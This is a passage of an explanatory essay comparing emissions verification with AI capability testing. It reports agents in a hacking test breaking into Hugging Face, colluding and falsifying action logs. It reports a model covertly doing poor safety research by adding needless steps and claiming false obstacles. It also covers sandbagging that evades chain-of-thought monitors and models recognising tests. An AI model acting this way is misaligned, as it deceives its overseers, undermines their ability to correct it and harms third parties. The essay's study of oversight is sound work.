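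A single multiplier, such as three, can't correct every official methane estimate, because the gap between official estimates and survey results varies. Technology Networks reports that one aerial survey's estimates for the parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado it covered were similar to or lower than those of the US Environmental Protection Agency. The Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for lower methane emissions, reports in *New Data Show U.S. Oil & Gas Methane Emissions Over Four Times* that a different aerial survey found emissions over four times the agency's estimates in regions with about 70% of onshore production in the contiguous United States. AI testers can't rely on a fixed correction either. Astra's score on the Provider Adapter was about 1.6 times its score on the Standard harness at the maximum reasoning setting, and 5.6 times at the low setting.

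Methane emissions are easier to measure than an AI model's capabilities. A flare releases a definite amount of methane over a year, and averaging measurements from many flights at random times would get closer to that amount. Tests of an AI model don't converge on an average in this way, because testers are looking for the best the model can do, and a new harness can always raise the best result found so far.

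### Making the effort standard and public

Testers could deal with some of this by agreeing on a standard level of effort and reporting exactly what they did. OpenAI advises evaluators to decide first what claim a test should support. To compare two models, they should give both the same tasks, scoring and budget, and the same harness or fixed set of harnesses. To find out what a model can do, they should use the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget that "a capable user would reasonably use". OpenAI also asks outsiders to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding agent, so that nobody judges them only on a stripped-down harness.

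The test report should describe the model, its settings, the harness, the tools, the number of attempts and the cost. It should also say whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. In one hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI says a score that is still rising should count only as the result for that harness and budget.

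Public bodies are beginning to make similar recommendations. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for measuring advanced AI, has published best practices for outside evaluators, including guidance on elicitation. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to specify the configuration they tested and report their uncertainty.

Academic researchers rarely disclose this much. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used an AI model to identify 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Of the papers whose full text could be analysed, 18.4% reported when the tests took place. Among those that tested models with adjustable reasoning, 21.2% reported whether it was on or off. On ARC-AGI-3, that setting changed Astra's score on the Standard harness by dozens of points.

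Gringras and Salahshoor also found that the model tested in the typical paper was well behind the best one available at the time, with a median gap of 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That figure depends heavily on estimated test dates. Among the 746 papers with a stated test date and a model scored on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting which model researchers tested and how. Their study covers academic papers, so it can't show how well developers report their own tests for dangerous capabilities.

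Small shortcomings in a test can add up, which is a good reason to use a checklist. If nine features of a test each independently reduce performance by 5%, the model shows only 63% of what it can do. If each reduces performance by 10%, it shows 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the effects aren't independent, since a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another.

Standard methods and full reporting would make scores much easier to interpret. Readers could see when two results came from different harnesses, and a regulator could ask for another test if the budget was too small. But a standard harness can go out of date. ARC Prize used the same harness for every model, which was fair in one sense, but the harness discarded reasoning that GPT-5.6 Sol's developer had trained the model to keep. The approved methods that the EU requires operators to stick to continue to give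 a reasonable estimate of a plant's emissions, whereas results from an old harness may stay comparable with each other while increasingly understating what the models can do.

### What a determined misuser would spend

A capable user's budget is a reasonable standard for testing ordinary work, but someone planning a serious attack may try much harder. On the Erdős problems, a user who stopped at $300 would have missed three of Astra's five solutions, though someone who badly wanted one particular proof would have kept spending.

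OpenAI sets a more demanding standard for tests of safeguards. It says testers should match the resources of the attacker the safeguards are meant to stop. The UK AI Security Institute did this when it tested GPT-5.5. Its experts found a way around the model's safeguards, then used Codex to build a harness that automatically applied the method to many harmful requests. The same reasoning should apply to capability tests, at least where the worry is deliberate misuse.

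Even matching the attacker's budget may not be enough. Suppose a misuser can make 60 attempts on the practice network with the testers' harness. If the testers also make 60 attempts and all of them fail, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 4.9%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the misuser would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once. To be 95% confident that the misuser's chance is no more than 5%, the testers would need about 3,500 failures in a row, 58 times the misuser's number of attempts. At $20 per attempt, the testing would cost about $70,000, compared with $1,200 for the attack.

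Testers do have some advantages over misusers. METR received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its guardrails removed, while a misuser would have to get past them without the developer noticing. Unless they steal the model, a misuser also can't freely retrain it while the developer keeps it on its own computers. Many would-be criminals know less than professional evaluators and wouldn't build a better harness. OpenAI warns that giving testers too large a budget can overstate a risk, which is a fair concern when the misuser is a lone amateur.

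The right amount of effort therefore depends on which attackers the test is meant to guard against. A test that matches a lone amateur's resources could be badly inadequate against a government with its own hacking teams. Evaluators could report results at several budgets, such as $300, $10,000 and $1 million per task, to show regulators which attackers the evidence covers. They would be able to afford the largest budgets for only a few tasks, and a better-funded attacker could still do more than the tests showed.

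## Whether the system under test can hide what it can do

Better tools and bigger budgets help testers only if the model makes full use of them. A model that deliberately does badly on a test is sandbagging, and its low score could mislead a developer who has done everything else right.

Emissions verifiers and AI auditors can both catch a company that leaves a boiler or an unfavourable test result out of its report. But an AI model, unlike a gas, might change its behaviour when someone measures it. If a model deliberately underperforms, an auditor could rerun the developer's tests, get the same low score and correctly conclude that the developer had reported it honestly, yet still miss what the model can do.

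### Volkswagen's test software

The closest precedent comes from car testing, not emissions trading. Regulators used to measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected this test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. The company's diesel cars met the US limits for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted many times as much on the road.

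Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by fitting portable instruments to diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens had far exceeded the limit, and regulators investigated. According to Gasser and colleagues, the US Environmental Protection Agency learned in 2015 that the company had cheated deliberately.

Regulators then stopped relying on the laboratory alone. The US agency told carmakers that it would also test cars under driving conditions outside the standard procedure. Since 2017, the EU has required new car models to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as a laboratory test. A road test is hard to cheat because it closely resembles ordinary driving, and software that kept emissions low throughout an ordinary drive would do most of what the regulators wanted.

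A coal plant has less opportunity to cheat this way because its emissions report covers all the fuel it burned that year, so running cleanly for a day wouldn't help. The laboratory test for cars used a short sample to represent years of driving. AI tests are more like that, because they use a limited set of tasks to represent everything customers might do with the model.

The Volkswagen case differs from a sandbagging model because people at Volkswagen decided to cheat and wrote code to do it, so investigators could look for both the people and the code. A model can adapt to tests without anyone planning it, as Gasser and colleagues warn, so its developer may not know that anything is wrong.

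Second, a car emits exhaust on every drive, but a model shows a dangerous capability only when someone asks it to do something dangerous. Watching a model do ordinary tasks can reveal a lot about how it behaves, but much less about whether it could help make a weapon.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, called its chain of thought, and counting the runs in which it mentions a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes several such counts:

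| Work the model was doing | Model | Runs that mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Replayed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding work | Several models | 0.76% |

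Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. It saw little misbehaviour but concluded that the results weren't substantial evidence of how well aligned the model was, because the testing period was short and Astra so often recognised the tests.

The replayed tasks are the closest thing in the table to a road test. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra carry out the last step of each, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, where 50% would have meant it couldn't tell them apart. The replays were therefore fairly realistic, but Astra still mentioned a test about 13 times as often as the models in the original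 work had. Some of that difference may come from Astra rather than the replays, since older models did much of the original work.

Test environments may be hard to keep realistic. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI has found that each generation of models is better at recognising tests, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation can look artificial to the next. Models don't have to be trained directly to recognise tests. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that mentions of testing can become more common while a developer is training a model only to be more capable.

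Awareness of a test can also change what a model does. In peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the test was a task that gave Anthropic's models an opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line only reduced it from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also concerns how the model behaves, which is easier to change at will than a score that depends on skill. (Cheating less takes no skill, but sandbagging convincingly might.)

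### Reading the model's reasoning

If a model deliberately does badly on a test, its chain of thought may reveal this. Developers therefore use other models, called monitors, to read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious. Being able to read the reasoning is one of the few advantages AI testers have over the engineers who tested Volkswagen's cars, since an engine produces no running record of why its settings changed.

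That advantage is shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and less likely to include incriminating information. Much of the difference came from Astra writing less. The UK AI Security Institute also estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a skilled person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve only those that take under 4 minutes. The institute cautioned that the estimate might be too high if similar problems had been in the training data.

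Astra was also better at controlling its chain of thought. OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in arbitrary ways, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. In chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can control its reasoning in this way could probably also keep incriminating statements out of it.

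OpenAI tested this more directly by telling models to sandbag. On a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, both Astra and Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor then checked their reasoning specifically for sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

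OpenAI also tried the first layer of its regular monitoring system, which checks the model's actions as well as its reasoning. This layer caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions, even when OpenAI hadn't told the models to avoid detection. Checking actions helps little here because a deliberate wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably".

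These results show what Astra can do when told to, and they don't establish that it sandbags on its own. More reassuringly, telling Astra only that a monitor would read its reasoning didn't make its sandbagging on the questions any harder to catch. And when OpenAI told it to secretly solve difficult maths problems while doing a programming job, a monitor that could see everything caught it every time. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't hide long reasoning inside innocent text, so the risk is mostly limited to things it can do without much reasoning, which may include choosing a wrong answer.

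In a different experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system during a hacking exercise, and a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a notice that this monitor was present, Astra wrote much less and the monitor missed some attacks, although nobody had told Astra to hide anything. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught them all.

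The trend seems to have continued. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the next version of Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and in some tests its reasoning was harder to monitor. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

### Poor work that nobody asked for

OpenAI has also found Astra underperforming without being told to. Mowshowitz quotes the company's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers noticed that on safety and alignment work, Astra added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. Its reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour.

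The researchers then built a programming test from matched tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on making AI more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the tasks looked like safety research and about 16% when they looked like capabilities work. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such gap.

Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggests the simpler explanation that Astra treats the tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing them outright. Mowshowitz is much more alarmed, because a model that quietly does safety research badly could help pass its faults on to its successors.

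Williams' explanation may be right, but it would still pose a problem for capability testing. Tests for dangerous capabilities ask about viruses, weapons and break-ins, so they look suspicious. A model that did half-hearted work on suspicious tasks would score below its true ability, even if it had no plan to deceive anyone.

Outright refusals are much easier to deal with because testers can see and count them. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge, and experts score 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly, for a raw score of 63.33%. It declined to answer 16 others, at least in full, and OpenAI counted those as correct to be cautious. That raised the score to 90%, above the experts' score. If Astra had given 16 plausible wrong answers instead, OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to adjust the score.

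The UK AI Security Institute had also looked for sabotage of safety research before Astra's release, using simulated tasks at an invented AI company, and found none. Sabotage is different from careless work, so both results could be correct. But finding no sabotage in an outside evaluation evidently didn't rule out a closely related problem in real use.

### An experiment in finding the sandbaggers

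To find out how well testers can spot sandbagging, researchers need models they know are sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the research non-profit FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were underperforming and on which tests.

The red team locked two of the models with a password, as in the elicitation experiments described earlier. Each locked model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with the password than without it, to prove it still had the ability. The other three scored at most 5 points below the models the red team had started from, but they could have harmless quirks that made them look suspicious. For comparison, the blue team also had a weaker model that it knew to be honest.

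Each team had three or four people. They started with a practice game, in which the red team didn't try very hard:

| Round | Time allowed | Blue team's methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 40 person-hours | Reading transcripts and changing prompts | Methods mostly worked, but missed one sandbagger |
| Final, first phase | 160 person-hours | Also examining signals inside the models | 1 of 5 models correct |
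| Final, second phase | 80 person-hours | Also training the models | 2 of 5 models correct |

In the first phase of the final, the blue team missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three honest models. It would have done better to call all five models honest, which would have been right for three of them.

Training was the most useful method. When the blue team trained the missed sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question, its score rose sharply, revealing that it had been sandbagging. The same training restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a rise didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

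This distinction matters less for deciding whether to release a model, because a regulator who wants to know how dangerous it is can use the higher score, whatever caused the lower one. It matters much more for deciding whether to trust the model, since a false accusation could lead a developer to discard a good one.

The training method had limits too, as it didn't restore the model's performance when the examples came from a different test, on which the model wasn't sandbagging. Testers therefore need permission to train the model and at least one correct answer to the kind of task they are testing. For the invented hacking test, an expert could break into one practice network and record the steps. Permission may be harder to get, since most outside evaluators have had only an ordinary user's access.

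The poor detection results don't translate directly into a failure rate for real tests. The study had only one blue team, and both sandbaggers came from the same base model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The red team had also trained the models to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing. This fairly imitates what a dishonest developer might do, but a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal it in its chain of thought, or be harder to unlock.

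### Two newer ways to look

In a study from October 2026, Haroen and colleagues train a model on invented documents that support some claim about the test. If the model then behaves differently, it was probably adjusting its behaviour to how it interpreted the situation. This method doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning or making the test look real.

They tried this on sandbagging with Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights are public. To make it sandbag, they instructed it to pursue a goal and conceal it. They then gave it ordinary data-analysis questions, either alone or with a note saying that the questions tested for dangerous capabilities and that high scores would count against the model.

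| Questions | Sandbagged before the extra training | Sandbagged after it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 0% |
| With the note | 43% | 96% |

Kimi's reasoning often expressed doubt about the note, but those doubts almost disappeared after it was trained on documents that supported the note. A tester could make the same comparison with an unfamiliar model and treat a big drop in performance on questions with the note as a warning sign. But Haroen and colleagues point out that a model without such a drop might still hide what it can do, because the documents may have failed to convince it.

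The training can also alter the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. In one set of programming tasks, Kimi's rate of cheating under active monitoring rose from 3% to 32%. But when the team applied the procedure to an ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B in a test of honesty, it found no hidden tendency, as expected.

In their November study, Niyigaba and colleagues looked for signs of sandbagging inside four models. They recorded the activity of attention heads when the models answered 400 questions honestly, and again when the instructions gave them an incentive to answer wrongly. They sorted the heads into groups that tended to be active together and counted the strong connections within each group. Under sandbagging, the share of possible connections that fell within a head's own group declined in all 16 comparisons, by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points.

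Those are small changes, and rewording the honest instructions could shift the share by up to 0.24 points. The pattern is consistent enough to be interesting, but the smallest sign of sandbagging and the largest effect of rewording are close in size. The method also requires comparing a model's answers with answers it gave when it was known to be honest. A tester who suspects a new model of sandbagging doesn't have those honest answers, and getting them is the problem the tester started with.

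### Recognising a test without hiding from it

A sceptic can reply that a model may know it is being tested without hiding what it can do. Students know when they are sitting an exam, and most try to do well. The hacking test with its hidden strings is also obviously an exercise, and a model can recognise this and still look for the strings.

OpenAI's researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published some support for this view in November. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real programming work. Infobae reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, when they should have done better if awareness of being tested made them fake good behaviour.

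The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seemed to matter more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it concerned warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, their results suggest that awareness of being tested can distort a test in either direction.

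The UK AI Security Institute had the same difficulty. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the test made it look more dangerous than it is.

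To hide a dangerous capability, a model must recognise the test, have a reason to sandbag (score badly on purpose), and be able to do so without getting caught. There is plenty of evidence that models recognise tests, and OpenAI's experiments suggest that Astra could sandbag undetected if told to. There is much less evidence that models have a reason to sandbag. Haroen and colleagues looked for a model that would conceal a goal of its own to get past oversight, and found none among 13 models with public weights. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 older models and places most of them in its lowest risk zone for deception and scheming, a category that includes sandbagging, with some reasoning models one zone higher.

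Models do sometimes underperform without being told to. Niyigaba and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models deliberately did badly in an artificial setting, without explicit instructions to do so. Astra did poor safety research in real work, but the cause is unclear and the tasks weren't tests for dangerous capabilities. None of these studies documents a model that hid a dangerous capability on its own initiative in a developer's pre-release tests.

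High scores are also evidence against widespread sandbagging. OpenAI placed Astra at its highest level for cybersecurity because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, so any attempt by Astra to hide its hacking ability largely failed.

But that argument works only for tests on which a model does well. OpenAI also concluded that Astra fell short of its highest level for biological and chemical weapons, and of the lower of its two thresholds for AI self-improvement. Those conclusions rest partly on scores that weren't high enough, and OpenAI's experiments suggest that its monitors would probably have missed a model that was deliberately keeping its scores low.

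## Whether checking after the fact is soon enough

If testers miss a dangerous capability before a model is released, someone may still discover it later. Emissions trading relies heavily on finding mistakes later. The verifier gives an opinion on a year that has already ended, and the regulator may find a mistake long after that. This is usually soon enough, because an operator can correct the mistake by surrendering more allowances.

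### Why a missing tonne can wait

If the invented coal plant under-reports its emissions by 10,000 tonnes and the regulator finds out 18 months later, the operator buys 10,000 allowances and surrenders them. Other plants can no longer use those allowances, and the cap limits the total, so they have to emit 10,000 tonnes less than they otherwise could have. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere and much of it stays there for centuries, so it hardly matters that the reduction happens at a different plant, or a year or two late. The same arrangement wouldn't work if a factory poisoned a river and killed its fish, because cleaner water in another river wouldn't reverse the damage.

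*Bundesrepublik Deutschland v Nordzucker AG* (2015), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, quotes Article 16 of the Emissions Trading Directive as it then stood. The article sets a flat penalty, at a basic rate of €100, for each tonne of emissions that an operator fails to cover with allowances by the deadline. An operator 10,000 tonnes short would pay €1 million and still have to surrender the missing allowances the following year. For other breaches, such as a faulty report, each member state sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

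### A sugar refinery's missing 2,673 tonnes

In the Nordzucker case, a shortfall came to light after a verifier had approved the company's emissions report. Nordzucker ran a German sugar refinery that used some of its steam to dry beet pulp for animal feed. Germany's environment ministry had told the industry that emissions trading covered boilerhouses in principle but not drying facilities. In its report for 2005, Nordzucker counted 40,288 tonnes of CO2 from its steam generator and left out the 2,673 tonnes from drying pulp. The verifier approved the report, and Nordzucker surrendered allowances for the reported total on time.

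The German authority found the omission after the deadline. Nordzucker corrected its report and surrendered another 2,673 allowances in April 2007, almost 16 months after the end of 2005. The authority then fined it €106,920, or €40 per missing tonne, the lower rate that applied in the scheme's first three years.

The Court ruled that the flat penalty didn't apply, because that penalty is for operators who surrender fewer allowances than their verified report states. An operator who acts in good faith may rely on the verifier's approval, since the operator can't predict what a regulator will find in a later check. Germany could still punish the faulty report under its own rules, after considering whether the operator had made an honest mistake or committed fraud.

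The Court of Justice of the European Union had been much stricter about lateness in *Case C-203/12* (2013). An operator that missed the deadline owed the full penalty even if it had held enough allowances all along, unless events beyond its control had prevented it from surrendering them. National courts couldn't reduce the amount.

Nordzucker's omission was 6.6% of its reported emissions. Under today's materiality level of 5% for a plant of that size, the verifier had missed a material misstatement. But everyone could agree on the size of the shortfall, and Nordzucker could make it up exactly. (Allowances were so plentiful in those years that surrendering more probably didn't cut anyone's emissions. That was a fault in the cap rather than in the timing.)

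### What a late correction can't repair

Some developers publish a model's weights (its parameters). Anyone can then copy the model, run it on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards. If a tester discovers six months later that the model can help make a weapon, the developer can delete its own copy but not the copies other people have made.

A developer that keeps the weights to itself can add a filter, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. But it can't undo what customers have already done with the model's help, and a thief who had copied the weights would still have them.

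Severe harm also can't be offset. If someone used a model to start an epidemic, no permit would prevent an equal number of deaths elsewhere, though a fine might make developers more careful and compensation might help the survivors. The coal plant's error is also limited, because the plant can't emit more carbon than it burns, but nobody knows in advance how much damage a single misuse of AI might do.

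Many AI failures are mild enough to correct later. If a model gives a company faulty code, the developer can fix the model and perhaps refund the customer. Checking after the fact is a problem mainly for the severe harms that tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to prevent.

Models also change much faster than power stations. The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. By the time an annual check was complete, several newer models might have overtaken the one it examined. A late finding could still matter, because a model that has lost the lead can still be in use and do harm. The finding could also cast doubt on newer models that were judged by comparison with the older one, as Opus 5.5 was with Mythos 5.1. But a verifier who finds a faulty meter can usually have it fixed for the same plant's next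 report, while an AI developer may already be testing a different model by the time a fault is found.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly a developer may have to decide. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the highest level for cybersecurity is Critical. A model reaches this level if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

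On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, a conclusion it had come to only the night before. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. A regulator does something similar when it replaces an unacceptable emissions report with a deliberately cautious estimate.

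By 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had stronger evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

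The successful attacks make that conclusion hard to dispute. OpenAI also had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough for release, and the evidence on that is less conclusive. In tests using prompts meant to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Astra therefore failed to refuse about one request in 12, although OpenAI's separate filters might have stopped those requests.

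OpenAI also gave the models hard hacking tasks with a chance to break into systems they weren't supposed to touch. Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra never did. But Astra attacked software outside its assignment in some of the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, so OpenAI's result doesn't establish that Astra always stays within its assignment.

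OpenAI began the release two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI reserved the most powerful hacking capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses came first so they could address vulnerabilities. A phased release lets developers do some of their later checking while relatively few people have access, but a gap of a few days leaves little time for it.

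Astra reached its first customers 27 days after the "cannot rule out" finding. If AI developers followed the emissions reporting calendar, OpenAI's verified report covering Astra would have been due on 31 March 2027, nearly seven months after the release.

### When the test does the damage

Even a check before release can come too late, because a model can cause harm while its developer is testing it. Testing coal does little harm, since a laboratory burns only about a gram to measure the energy in it. But in July 2026, during a hacking test, OpenAI agents (copies of a model working on tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets.

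Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstruct the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In the test, ExploitGym, each agent was supposed to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string. The test's creators estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of the target programs couldn't be exploited that way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but some that were stuck noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and one of them set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents went on to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

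Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the hidden strings without using the flaw. They believed, though, that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had never set up such a check, but the agents looked for ways to fool it. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. By the afternoon of 11 July, they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

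OpenAI made the test more dangerous by switching off the classifiers that normally block hacking, as testers often do in capability tests. Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Good elicitation can therefore make a test riskier as well as more accurate, so the test needs stronger containment.

Other developers have had similar trouble. Anthropic has disclosed that its models breached three organisations during tests.

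About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. A rule requiring an assessment before release might never have applied to that model. To stop the attack, someone would have had to contain the agents properly in advance or notice what they were doing at the time.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring hadn't covered every test and training run in which models used tools. OpenAI now requires it for all such tests and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on models at least as capable as Sol. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false, and are expected to pause the work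 if they can't. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers more than a day after finding the credentials. An alert within that time could have stopped them, if the monitor had recognised what was happening.

### Investigating the July attack

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings 44 days after the attack ended. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run its models.

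Wijk and colleagues found behaviour that few testers would have thought to look for. Agents assigned work to each other, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The agents also learned to falsify the record of their actions, so that an agent appeared to run one command while it actually ran another. About 7% of the records the researchers examined contained such fakes. All the fakes they found were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out having missed more skilful ones.

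Investigators need records that the system under investigation can't alter. If a coal plant loses a delivery note, its supplier should still have an invoice. Unlike coal, an AI system might be able to alter the records of what it did. AI developers therefore have to keep secure logs from the start, because reconstructing them afterwards may be impossible.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. They had planned to stay two days, working from about 285 records that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided a second set of 1,196 records that overlapped with the first. They significantly expanded and revised their report as a result. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues say that any important redactions are marked in the text.

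The investigation covered seven agreed questions about events up to 13 July. It left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

Most of the records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. About 5% of the attacking agents also ran on Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. In TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), Greenblatt calls the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Still, the investigators established far more in a few weeks than they could have by hand.

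Incidents can also improve the tests run before the next release. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build the test in which Sol targeted forbidden systems and Astra didn't. This is probably the best argument for later checks, since testers can't design a test for a problem nobody has imagined.

But people can learn from a failure only if it is small enough to recover from. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. Investigations may also take too long. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to trace bad behaviour back to the training that caused it, which could take weeks or months, and the developer may have trained another model by then.

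### Reports within days and audits once a year

Incident reports can reach a regulator much sooner than the results of an investigation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to believe one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The EU rules give developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

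How much these reports reveal depends on what counts as an incident. In Illinois, the theft of a model's weights counts in itself only if it results in death or injury, and by then the thief could have been using the model for months. The Hugging Face attack isn't known to have injured anyone. It might have qualified under a separate category, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

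Illinois also requires an annual audit, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state to do so. The duty applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the developer followed the law and how well its internal controls work. The law doesn't specifically require the auditor to repeat the capability tests.

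A yearly schedule suits this kind of audit better than it suits a test of one model, because a company's procedures usually outlast its models. Suppose a developer slightly shortens its biology tests before each of four releases. Each cut might look reasonable alone, but an auditor who compared all four could see the pattern. If the first model was dangerous, though, customers might have had it for most of a year by the time of the audit.

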